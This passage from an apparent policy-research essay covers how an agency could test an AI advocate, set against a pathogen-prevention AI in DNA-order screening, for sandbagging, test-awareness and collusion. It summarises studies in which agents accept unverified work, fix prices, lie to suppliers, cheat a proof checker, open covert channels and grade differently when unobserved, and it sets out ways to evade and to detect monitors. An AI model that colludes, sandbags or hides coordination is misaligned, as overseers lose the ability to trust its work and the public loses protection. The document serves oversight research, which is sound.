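People then give each filing two scores. The first records whether the advocate found the flaw. The second records whether the advocate pressed it by explaining the flaw, supporting the point with evidence and asking for a suitable remedy. An advocate that writes two pages about delays to research and mentions the flawed definition only in its last sentence has found the flaw but hardly pressed it. The scorers should not know which system wrote a filing.

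An AI scorer might misjudge which points matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract review in which an AI agent correctly identified a renewal clause as the main problem. The AI judge failed the agent for not flagging a punctuation error. A human expert pointed out that the clause would have tied the customer in for three years.

An advocate that catches all 60 flaws in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 5%, which would mean about ten missed flaws a year on 200 flawed requests. If the true miss rate is *p* and the flaws are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, which suits a test where only a high miss rate matters. A two-sided interval would reach about 6%. A single miss in 60 raises the one-sided limit to 7.7%. To bring it down to 1%, the advocate would have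 to catch 299 flaws without a miss.

The limits are much wider for any one type of flaw. If 20 of the 60 flaws are hard and the advocate catches them all, its miss rate on hard flaws could still be 14%. If only five concern the most dangerous pathogens and it catches all five, its miss rate on those could still be 45%. An advocate that holds back only on such cases could easily pass, so the agency should plant more flaws where it expects the advocate to be most cautious.

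The agency can test a candidate advocate for a preference by having it argue each side of the same file in separate sessions. The agency first plants a weakness in each side's case, such as an overbroad definition in the request and an expired safety certificate in the laboratory's reply. Suppose the candidate presses 54 of 60 weaknesses when it argues for the restriction but only 36 of 60 when it argues for the laboratory, a gap of 30 percentage points. The laboratory's points may be harder to find, so the agency gives a reference advocate the same test. If the reference advocate presses 51 and 48, a gap of five points, the candidate's excess gap is 25 points. If the four results are independent, the 95% interval for that excess runs from about 5 to 45 points. The candidate probably argues the laboratory's side less well, but the test gives only a rough estimate of the difference.

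The candidate should file at the same stage in both roles. When Carro and colleagues had debaters take turns, the judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The second speaker also sees an extra argument to attack.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

A gap between the two sides could come from a lack of skill. A model trained on far more text about threats than about laboratory work would press more points for the restriction even if it tried equally hard on both sides. The agency therefore needs to examine the 24 flaws that the candidate failed to press for the laboratory.

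The agency can give those files to fresh sessions of the same model with a different job, such as checking a request for weaknesses before the prevention AI files it. Suppose the model now lists 14 of the 24 flaws. Inability then doesn't explain why its filings were weak on those 14. For the other ten, the agency trains a copy of the model on a few objections that people have written to similar flaws in other files, and the copy raises five. These five are ambiguous, because the training may have taught the copy something new. Neither method gets the model to raise the last five. If the reference advocate finds four of them, the candidate probably has a blind spot for those four, and the fifth may be too hard for either advocate.

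Each step needs several runs, since a model may find a flaw once by luck. If it lists the flaw in five out of five reviews but in none of five filings, luck is an unlikely explanation. Leaving out a point can also be good advocacy, as when a lawyer with one excellent argument drops three mediocre ones, so the scorers should check whether the advocate left out a strong point while pressing weaker ones. A correct answer to a direct question such as "Does this definition include harmless relatives?" is poor evidence that the model can find the flaw unaided, because the question points to it.

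For the 14 flaws that the model could state, the agency can change one thing at a time and see whether the filings improve:

| Change | Likely explanation if the filings improve |
|---|---|
| The same kind of flaw appears in a request to loosen a restriction, so that objecting favours caution | The model's values favour prevention |
| The file names a human official as the author of the request | The model was protecting another AI system |
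| The instructions say that the result will not affect the advocate's own training | The model was underperforming strategically |
| The instructions permit discussion of genome details | A safety policy was blocking the argument |

None of these changes is conclusive on its own. The model may treat a human official just as gently as the prevention AI, as happened with human employees in the peer-preservation replication. A sentence about training may change the model's behaviour simply because it mentions a consequence, so the agency should also try a sentence that mentions a consequence unrelated to the advocate. The test would also miss restraint that depends on how the opponent behaves, because the candidate responds to a fixed file.

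### If the advocate recognises the test

The models in the UK audit did worse on tests than they could have. An advocate might do the opposite and press every planted flaw when it recognises a test, but hold back on real requests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites earlier evidence that leading models can behave differently during evaluations. Kahn reports that some models in the peer-preservation study graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was.

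Planted files can contain clues that they are planted, such as a slightly different style in the altered definition or dates that don't match. To check for this, the agency can show another AI system pairs of requests, one planted and one real, and ask it to pick out the planted one. If it succeeds in 70 of 100 pairs, when guessing would give about 50, the advocate may be able to tell them apart too. Asking the advocate whether it thinks a file is a test is less useful, since an advocate that was hiding something could say no.

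The agency can then add planted requests to the advocate's normal work. Five a month would add little to the roughly 83 real ones, and would total 60 in a year. Someone outside the agency should keep the list of planted requests and withdraw each one after the advocate files but before the adjudicator rules, so that no laboratory loses its supply because of a test.

The agency can also compare planted flaws with real ones that later investigations confirm. Suppose the candidate advocate presses 57 of 60 planted flaws (95%) but only 24 of 40 real ones (60%). The reference advocate presses 90% of the planted flaws and 80% of the real ones, so the real flaws are somewhat harder, but not by enough to explain the candidate's drop. The candidate may have recognised the planted files, or it may share the prevention AI's blind spots, which planted flaws are less likely to expose.

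To separate these explanations, the agency can take confirmed real flaws that the advocate hasn't seen and present each one in two separate sessions, once in a file that looks live and once under a heading that announces an evaluation. If the advocate presses more of the flaws under the heading, its test results overstate what it does in service. If the heading makes no difference, the advocate may still have recognised both versions as tests. The agency should then plan on the 60% that the advocate achieved on real requests rather than the 95% from the test.

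## When restraint pays both systems

Tests on fixed files cannot reveal restraint that depends on how the opponent behaves. In service, the prevention AI and the advocate meet about four times every working day, and each can see what the other did last time. Whether they benefit from holding back depends mostly on how the agency scores them.

### The repeated game

Suppose each system can either contest a case hard or go easy. The advocate goes easy by not challenging the definition of a threat, and the prevention AI does so by accepting the advocate's estimate of the laboratory's losses. The points below combine each system's rewards for verdicts and for closing cases quickly.

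| | Prevention AI contests | Prevention AI goes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate contests | 2 each | Advocate 4, prevention AI 1 |
| Advocate goes easy | Advocate 1, prevention AI 4 | 3 each |

In a single case, each system scores higher by contesting, whatever its opponent does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the opponent holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the opponent contests. So both contest and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

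When the same two systems keep meeting, each can retaliate in later cases. Suppose each goes easy until the other contests, and from then on always contests. Let *w* be the weight a system gives to the next case compared with this one, so that a point in the next case is worth *w* points now, a point in the case after that *w*², and so on. Going easy throughout is worth:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

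Contesting now earns 4, but the opponent then contests every later case, so the total is:

4 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*)

Going easy is worth at least as much as attacking when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or when *w* is at least 1/2. An attack gains one point today and loses one point in every later case. At a weight of 1/2, those later losses add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which equals one point.

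With four cases a day, the next one is only hours away, so a system whose points add up over a year has a weight close to 1. Restraint can therefore last once it starts, but it may not start. If both systems always contest, neither has a reason to change, since going easy alone would earn it 1 point instead of 2. Each system also needs some way to tell whether the other held back.

A language model doesn't have to calculate any of this. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. The weight on later cases can come from a developer that trains both models on a year of cases, from notes the systems keep between cases, or from an agency that renews the versions with the highest annual totals.

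### How scoring removes the joint gain or restores it

Now suppose the agency scores only the verdict. The advocate gains a point when the adjudicator refuses or narrows a request and loses one when the adjudicator approves it. The prevention AI's score is the opposite, so the two scores always add up to zero and no pattern of behaviour can raise both averages. If mutual restraint helped the advocate, it would hurt the prevention AI by the same amount, and the prevention AI would do better to contest.

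Restraint can last if both systems get a small bonus for going easy together. Each system earns 0 when both contest. If only one contests, it earns 1 and the other earns −1. If both go easy and the case closes the same day, each earns a bonus of *b*. Going easy throughout is then worth *b* / (1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight a system gives the next case relative to the current one. Switching to contesting earns 1 now and nothing later, so restraint can last when *w* is at least 1 − *b*. Without a bonus, no weight below 1 is enough. A bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/2, and if the systems weight the next case at 95%, a bonus of 0.05 is enough.

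An agency can unintentionally reward both systems for arguing less. It might reward settlements because they save the adjudicator's time, charge both systems' computing to one budget and split the savings between them, or reappoint both only if nobody complains about delays. A fixed deadline is safer than a reward for speed because it applies no matter how hard the two systems argue.

Opposed scores also give a developer no reason to prefer either verdict if it receives both systems' scores. Its points from verdicts add up to zero whichever system wins, so it can raise its total only through the bonus.

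### Whether capable systems would cooperate anyway

Researchers disagree about whether any design can stop very capable systems from colluding. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that one can. According to his later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion is easier among a few similar actors that communicate freely, make the same kind of decision repeatedly, see each other's actions and all know that this is their situation. It is harder among many diverse actors with opposed objectives, limited communication and one-off decisions, especially if a single defector can ruin it. Drexler adds that designers have reasons unrelated to collusion to prefer the harder conditions. For example, diverse critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results.

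When Drexler made the argument again in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, gave the standard reply. If twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, they could model each other's reasoning and cooperate with those they expected to do the same. Yudkowsky thought human designers would be foolish to assume they had blocked every way of doing this. In his view, a system would have a reason to betray another whose goals were the exact opposite of its own, but current training methods cannot set goals that precisely.

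This objection also applies to the zero-sum score. A developer can make two scores add up to zero without making the systems' goals directly opposed. If both systems would rather stay in service than have the agency scrap the arrangement, they share an interest that neither score reflects.

Drexler answered that dismissing his approach would take something like a theorem. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. Another participant objected that copies of the same system may have no reason to betray each other. Nobody yet knows how to train a system to treat its own copy as a stranger. Drexler replied that designers must sometimes count several copies as a single source of information, but that limits on communication can still stop copies from coordinating on anything new.

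One commentator found Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but expected collusion in an unrestricted two-player contest such as debate to become almost certain as systems approach superintelligence. An agency that sets one prevention AI against one advocate has therefore chosen the arrangement hardest to defend on either Drexler's view or the commentator's. How much each condition matters is still unclear, and the Cooperative AI Foundation says it would like to fund work on general results about what makes collusion easier or harder.

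A standing pair meets most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion:

| Condition that helps collusion | A standing prevention AI and advocate |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Only two, so each has one opponent to accommodate |
| Partial collusion is enough | Partly true: either system can end mutual restraint by contesting, but the laboratories lose as soon as the advocate alone goes easy |
| Similar actors | True if they share a developer or base model, less so under strict lineage rules |
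| Free communication | Each reads everything the other files; a private channel exists only if the agency allows one |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | About 1,000 cases a year, with the arguments on record |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Likely, since the instructions and past cases show both that they will meet again |

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, add two conditions from research on cartels. Collusion is more stable when newcomers find it hard to enter and when outside monitoring is weak. Few developers can supply an advocate that is both capable and cleared to read pathogen files, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from checking the record.

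### Pairs that stopped checking each other

The nearest experiment is in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, which Shi, Zhang and Yang published in September 2026. They had pairs of agents work through ten rounds of tasks such as testing code and querying databases, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Luo, Fu and colleagues used the same environment for a follow-up, *PROVE* (2026). In each round, an agent does its own task, exchanges five short messages with its partner, then accepts or rejects the partner's work. Both agents remember earlier rounds.

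The rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had received its partner's complete work log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the five messages could carry only 1,000 in total, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything.

But the reward favored accepting a partner's work over rejecting it. Both agents received ten points whenever either one correctly judged the other's work. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the partner's work was correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting it earned 1.3.

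Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. Rzeczpospolita reports that this became the norm in 79% of runs and happened in 66% of all rounds. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of their runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically took the risk and earned the reward, and the other then followed (62.5%). In 68% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents separately decided to ignore the rule without discussing it, which is the closest of the three patterns to tacit collusion.

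The researchers built in both the joint reward and the impossible rule, so the 94% figure doesn't estimate how often an advocate and a prevention AI would collude. The agents were also partners rather than opponents, and most of the work they accepted was correct. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested three models in the same environment. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding read the logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Their earlier collusion was apparently an adaptation to a rule they couldn't satisfy.

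In the original study, the researchers also found that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when they rewarded acceptance itself. This doesn't fit simple point-seeking. Rzeczpospolita takes it to mean that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as a way of judging the work accurately.

The DNA case would produce feedback much like this experiment's if the agency told the advocate after each case whether its position was right. Most requests are sound, so an advocate that objects whenever the file leaves a point unproven could be told it was wrong up to 80% of the time, while one that concedes without examining the file would usually be told it was right.

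Luo and colleagues calculate how large a penalty would remove the advocate's incentive to concede. In their calculation, a correct position earns one point, an incorrect one loses a point, and conceding a flawed request carries an extra penalty. If a share *p* of requests is sound and the advocate cannot tell which ones, conceding scores higher on average unless the penalty exceeds (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*). This threshold is 6 points when 80% of requests are sound and 16 when 90% are. A score based on outcomes therefore gives the advocate more reason to stop examining requests as the prevention AI improves.

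Their remedy is to train agents with a reward based on evidence. An agent loses a point for accepting work without the log, even if the work is correct. On ten task sequences that the model had not seen in training, collusion fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, with no detectable loss in task success. A trained agent with an untrained partner accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

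An agency could likewise reward the advocate, whatever the ruling, for checking a definition against the biological literature before conceding. In the experiment, a program could confirm that a log had arrived by comparing text, but it would take an expert to judge whether an advocate had checked a definition properly.

### Pricing agents

Pricing experiments are a clearer case of restraint without communication. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple programs learned to set prices by trial and error. The programs came to charge above-competitive prices, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

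Collusion between such programs tends to break down when one faces a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. Language models seem to depend less on a particular partner. Cahyono reports that, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, collusion survived between language models of different sizes, but not between language models and the simpler programs. Adding sellers weakened it, though not steadily.

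High prices don't always show that firms are holding back because of each other. Cahyono simulated five markets, each with two firms run by GPT-6 Luna. Prices in three markets settled in a range that counted as collusive, while prices in the other two stayed above what a monopolist would charge. New firms also started above the monopoly price, so the experiment had no competitive baseline.

All these results come from simulated markets, where a price is a single number that a rival can watch and match. A prevention AI would find it harder to judge the advocate's effort from a filing. This should make restraint harder to sustain than it is between two sellers, unless the systems settle on something easy to recognise, such as never mentioning definitions.

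### Measures and what they cost

Opposed scoring should come first, because it stops both systems from gaining by restraint. Its main drawback is that it rewards misleading wins as much as honest ones, and manipulative rhetoric sways human verdicts. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI testing firm, in which three models ran competing vending machines with instructions to maximise profit and outperform the others. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 a drink and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements and lied to suppliers. The rivalry undermined the price-fixing, but the models competed by deceit.

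A score based only on verdicts also takes a point from the advocate each time it concedes, which gives it an incentive to contest all 800 sound requests. The agency could instead score both systems on what a later audit finds. But if the scores must stay exactly opposed, the prevention AI gains a point whenever the advocate wrongly defeats a sound request, so it can gain by defending sound requests badly. Penalizing only the side that misleads avoids this problem, although both systems can then avoid penalties by arguing less. The best compromise is probably to score the verdict and add penalties for proven falsehoods that are small enough that neither system gains much by staying quiet.

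Varying the pairings delays retaliation. If each case pairs the prevention AI with one of *k* advocates at random, an attack in the original game still gains one point, but retaliation comes only when the same two meet again. Restraint then requires a weight of at least *k* / (*k* + 1) on the next case, which is 5/6 with five advocates and about 95% with twenty. Systems that weight the next case at 99% could still hold back.

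Cahyono's experiments suggest that replacing one agent does little to stop collusion while the reward for it continues. Cahyono took 45 saved runs in which collusion had formed and replaced one agent with a new one. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer was a different model. After the reward stopped, newcomers of the same model never accepted unverified work, but their partners often continued to accept it.

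Rotation also loses expertise. An advocate that has read 200 files from one prevention AI may have learned that the AI tends to treat harmless relatives as threats. A replacement would have to learn this for itself.

Clearing the systems' memory between cases removes the record they need to retaliate. When Cahyono told agents that the reward had stopped, two of the three models still colluded in at least 97% of rounds, and the third did so in 56%. Wiping both agents' memory when the reward stopped ended collusion in every run. When Cahyono removed only the messages, the private notes or the stated reasons from each model's memory, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted item. While the reward continued, fresh pairs of DeepSeek agents colluded again in all 15 runs, even after a full wipe.

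An advocate without memory also has no record of past mistakes, such as a wrong definition used last month. The agency can partly make up for this by having people write a file of confirmed errors and rulings that leaves out how the two systems argued. It should also stop the developer from training the next version on old exchanges, because that could bring back the same habits.

A ban on private channels means that everything the systems exchange goes into a record the adjudicator can read. Models do use secret ways to coordinate when they have them. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents such tools in two games. The agents accepted whenever this gave them an advantage, even though the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others. In the simulated auctions in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, one seller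 drew up a rota and told another to sit out. An AI reviewer scored the games out of ten for illegality, and 75% of Grok 4's games scored seven or more, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's.

The agency also has to make sure the ban works. Luo and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate turned a package repository into a shared message board. Similar models may not need a channel to coordinate. Cahyono cites research in which models from the same family more often made the same choice when they couldn't communicate.

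Without a private channel, the systems cannot quickly clear up a technical misunderstanding, so some cases will take longer. The agency should not try to save that time by capping the evidence in a filing. In the experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang, the tight limit on messages made the rule impossible to follow.

If several critics can each object, a flaw goes unchallenged only when all of them miss it or hold back. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators avoided low-cost plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to compete. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to cheat the proof checker, and the trick spread through a shared library and private messages. But other agents checked suspicious proofs, warned others and filed complaints.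 All 100 ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so copies of one model don't always protect each other, at least at that level of ability.

The critics should file their objections separately, before they see one another's. Idowu and colleagues explain that sealed bids weaken cartels in a similar way, because a member can undercut the others without their noticing at once. The agency could also reward the critic that first reports a flaw the others left out, much as competition authorities spare the first company that confesses to a cartel. Rewarding the first report encourages hasty objections, so the agency should give the reward only after a person has confirmed the flaw.

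Adding critics raises costs and produces more mistaken objections. If an agency tried to limit both by giving the whole panel a bonus when cases close quickly, every critic would have the same reason to withhold objections.

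## Tests that can reveal collusion

Opposed scores and varied pairings give the advocate less to gain from holding back, but someone still has to check whether it does. A test can distinguish collusion from a blind spot or general weakness because a colluding advocate's effort depends on its opponent. It objects to an overbroad definition from some opponents and drops the objection with others, depending on who they are or how they behaved in earlier cases.

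### Changing the opponent but not the file

The basic test gives the advocate an identically worded request in two separate sessions and changes only something about the opponent. The tester can have a different prevention system write the replies, name a different author in the file, edit the advocate's record of past cases so that the opponent seems to have contested everything, or remove that record. If a new name is enough to make the advocate argue harder, the advocate is responding to the opponent's identity, and if only the edited record has this effect, it is responding to the opponent's past conduct.

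Suppose the tester uses 60 requests with one planted flaw each. The advocate presses 45 of the flaws against an unfamiliar opponent (75%) and 30 against its usual one (50%), a difference of 25 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.085

The 95% interval would then run from about 8 to 42 points. Because both sessions use the same files, the tester can get a more precise estimate by comparing results file by file. If the advocate pressed 27 flaws against both opponents, 18 only against the unfamiliar one, 3 only against the usual one and 12 against neither, the interval would narrow to about 11 to 39 points. If the opponent made no difference, the 21 files with different results should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur in fewer than two of every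 thousand tests.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others. The usual opponent may write better replies, so the tester should score the advocate's first filing, which it writes before seeing any reply. The advocate may have learned from past rulings that this adjudicator rejects challenges to definitions. To check, the tester can leave the rulings in the record and change only how the opponent behaved. An unfamiliar name may also make the advocate suspect a test and argue harder. If so, it should argue just as hard when the file carries its usual opponent's name but looks like a test in some other way.

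A swap can also miss collusion if the advocate keeps its memory. In Cahyono's experiments, agents colluded by accepting work they couldn't verify. After the reward had stopped, GPT-6 Luna agents still did this in 88% of their verdicts with their former partner and 73% with a newcomer. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 100% to 56%, and DeepSeek agents accepted nearly everything from both. A swap test would therefore have shown a gap of 15 points, 44 points or almost nothing for the same habit, depending on the model. Telling the GPT-6 Luna agents about the replacement made no difference. Wiping both agents' memory did end the collusion, so a swap test needs a third session in which the advocate has no record of past cases.

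The advocate might collude with a new opponent as readily as with the old one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different language models in a simulated market changed which firms profited but not the average level of collusion. An advocate that goes easy on every opponent will perform similarly against all of them, so the tester also needs a measure of what the advocate could achieve with full effort.

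### Separating talk from action

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used such a measure to audit teams of AI agents that divide up work, such as software tasks or hospital patients. Each task has a scoring rule, so the researchers could calculate the best joint result and measure any shortfall. To look for collusion between two agents, they compared the reward those two missed with the reward the rest of the team missed. An AI judge separately rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion, from 0 to 5.

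Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on the same ten versions of a task, with and without a private channel between two of the agents. Nobody told the agents to collude. The private channel raised the judge's rating by an average of 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The two agents' advantage over the rest rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what they did. Eleven of the 19 models showed some increase in advantage, but about half would do so by chance. The researchers then reran GPT-4.1 mini, which had shown one of the larger increases, on 50 versions and found a real but imprecise gain. They treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for its earlier result.

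The researchers call the gap between words and deeds "collusion on paper". For example, two Kimi K2 agents told to favour each other passed over better tasks that were still free. The judge's rankings of 36 transcripts also matched people's only roughly, with a correlation of 0.67 on whether collusion had occurred and about 0.4 on two more detailed questions. The researchers give no false-alarm rate. An agency that suspended advocates for collusive talk could remove some that were still arguing properly, and would miss a pair that held back without discussing it.

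Restriction requests have no known best score, but the agency can plant flaws in them and use the number that a reference advocate presses as a benchmark. If the reference advocate presses 48 of the 60 flaws, the advocate in the example presses 18 fewer against its usual opponent and 3 fewer against the unfamiliar one. An advocate that pressed 30 against both would pass the swap test but fall 18 short of the benchmark each time. A blind spot or sandbagging could cause that shortfall as well as collusion, and the agency would have to rule these out separately.

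### Comparing the partner with an outsider

Two systems might also coordinate through a code that ordinary readers cannot see. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes looking for the code in the recipient's behaviour. The tester rewords a message without changing its meaning, then replays both versions to the intended partner and to an outsider. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history but no private instructions or notes. If the wording carries a code, only the partner should react to the change.

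The measure is the change in the partner's behaviour minus the change in the outsider's. Each change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action after the original message and after the reworded one. Suppose the partner lowers its price 80% of the time after the original message and 20% after the reworded one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its change is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.6. If the outsider behaves the same way after both versions, its change is 0 and the measure is 0.6.

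Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, and replayed 40 turns from ten markets for each kind of collusion. When two sellers had a secret code, the gap was 0.59 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). It stayed high when the seller using the code also stated an intention openly, even if that intention conflicted with the coded message. In the markets without a code, the gap was between −0.10 and −0.01 and no interval lay above zero, so the test produced no false alarms. An AI monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because the sellers talked openly about minimum prices. A monitor that read only one seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, although a pair was colluding in 40 of them.

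The researcher had supplied the code, and the sellers did not know about the test or try to defeat it. The test found nothing when two sellers shared a reward and sent neutral messages, and it cannot detect a code that depends on what a message is about. In the DNA case, the advocate would most likely hold back by never mentioning definitions. That is a choice of topic, so the test would miss it. The test is still worth running if the agency suspects hidden signals in the filings.

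### Looking inside the models

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for collusion in the models' internal activity instead of their messages. Like the sandbagging auditors, they used probes, but they also combined the results from all the agents in a group. Four agents worked together, and in some runs two of them had secret instructions to collude. The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions and then applied them, without retraining, to other situations, including sabotaged code reviews and a blackjack game in which two players secretly cooperated.

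In the blackjack game, the best detection method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. This score is the probability that the detector rates a random colluding run as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Monitors that read the conversation did much worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

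The other results are less encouraging for an agency. No single way of combining the probes worked best across tasks, so the agency couldn't be sure in advance which to choose. The probes also transferred only partly to settings where agents began colluding without being told to, which is the kind of collusion to expect from an advocate. Transcripts might not help either, since agents in one of these settings mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which probes still ranked runs well when agents knew about the monitoring, but could catch far fewer collusive runs at a fixed threshold.

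*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reran the detectors and looked at false alarms. On scenarios outside the training set, the best methods scored 0.79 to 0.85, but they caught only 17% to 23% of colluding runs when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. The 1% is uncertain because no set had more than 36 honest runs, and one false alarm in 36 is almost 3%. A detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 8%, which would mean about 80 false alarms a year if there were 1,000 honest filings a year.

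The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has unless the agency runs the model itself. Some of the group measures check whether a few agents stand apart from the rest, which is impossible in a group of one prevention AI and one advocate.

The four tests cover different forms of collusion:

| Form of collusion | Opponent swap | Loss and talk | Listening test | Internal activity |
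|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement in messages | Yes, if the advocate acts on it | Yes | No | Probably |
| Private code in the wording | Yes, if the new opponent lacks the code | Only through the loss | Yes | Yes, when researchers told the agents to collude |
| Unspoken restraint learned from past cases | Yes, if the tester also changes or removes the record | Only through the loss | No | Partly |

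### The case for certification

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that AI agents should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. In its main experiment, two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The researchers measured collusion as:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

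When the agents were told only to maximise profit, each firm earned an average of 27.36, compared with 22.30 under full competition and 33.75 if the two had acted as a monopoly, which gives a score of 0.44. The score fell to 0.28 when the instructions also said that someone would monitor the agents' behaviour. It stayed at 0.44 when they said instead that someone would monitor the agents' thoughts, and was 0.28 with both warnings. The paper calls the overall reduction marginal, and with 20 runs of each version, the intervals overlap so much that there may have been no reduction.

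Telling the agents not to collude raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93. Profits still fell, because the agents set prices badly. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better. Cahyono also found that the effect of a warning depends on the model. A message that named the violation and deducted ten points cut collusion from 83% of rounds to 19% for GPT-6 Luna, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of rounds. An agency therefore can't rely on telling the advocate in its instructions that the agency tests for collusion.

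Reading the advocate's reasoning may not reveal collusion either. The researchers moved a model's score from 0.01, almost full competition, to 0.78 by adjusting its internal activity. An AI judge that read the model's written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of seven judges tracked the change.

The paper therefore proposes basing certification on what agents do. The tests should be unpublished, change often, and include both opponents known to collude and opponents known to compete. The certificate should cover one fixed set of instructions and lapse if anyone retrains the model or adds to those instructions. It should also require sensible prices, so that an agent cannot pass by competing irrationally. The equivalent for an advocate is to count the strong points it presses rather than its objections.

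Critics might reply that simulated markets are too simple to predict real behaviour. The paper answers that real markets, with stable competitors who meet repeatedly, should make coordination easier. Critics might also reply that the law already tolerates tacit collusion between human firms, to which the paper answers that the law does so because people find such collusion hard to sustain. The legal objection hardly matters for an advocate, since an agency can require certification in its contract. The doubt about simulations matters more, because experiments on prices cannot predict how often an advocate would hold back in a dispute over DNA orders. A certificate would therefore have to be based on tests with files like the agency's own.

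### When to test and what a failure means

The public office that selects the advocate should run the tests, because the screening agency and the developer both have reasons to prefer that the tests find no problems. The developer would give the office access to the model but would not see the test files or know the test dates.

Before the appointment, the office lets the two systems argue a few hundred practice cases under the scoring they will have in service, then runs the swap test. A short trial could miss collusion that takes time to form. When Cahyono fully wiped the pairs' memories but kept the reward in place, all the DeepSeek pairs colluded again within five rounds, but only four of 15 Gemini pairs and two of 15 GPT-6 Luna pairs did.

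The office runs tests at random times during service. If it planted 60 flawed requests over a year and gave half of them an unfamiliar author, it would have only 30 requests in each group, and the margin of error on a 25-point difference would be about 24 points. Replaying the files is more efficient because each planted request supplies a pair of results. The office takes the exact material the advocate received in a live case, changes the opponent's name or removes the record of past cases, and gives it to a copy of the advocate.

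Replays can also use real requests, which helps if the advocate behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the copy raises an objection that the live filing left out, a person checks whether the objection is sound. Some differences will be random. In Denamganaï's experiments, the most common reply in an unaltered replay matched the original action in 84% of turns in one set of markets and 92% in another. The office should therefore replay some files unchanged to measure how much the filings vary by chance.

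The office repeats the tests after any change to either system's weights, instructions, memory or scoring. The previous version stays in service until the new one passes.

The office suspends the advocate if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above zero, the reference advocate shows no similar difference, and a repeat on 60 new files gives the same result. Without the repeat, an honest advocate would meet the first condition by chance in about 2.5% of tests, so in a year with four tests it would have about a 10% chance of meeting it at least once. The repeat lowers that yearly chance to about 0.25%. After a suspension, a different advocate takes over, the 14-day limit on unreviewed suspensions applies, and people re-examine the requests approved since the last clean test.

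A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the margin of error stays near 14 points, a test on 60 files would detect a true 25-point difference about 95% of the time, but a 10-point difference only about 30% of the time. A 10-point difference would still mean 20 more flaws left unargued in a year with 200 flawed requests. To detect a difference that small 80% of the time, the office would need about 230 files.

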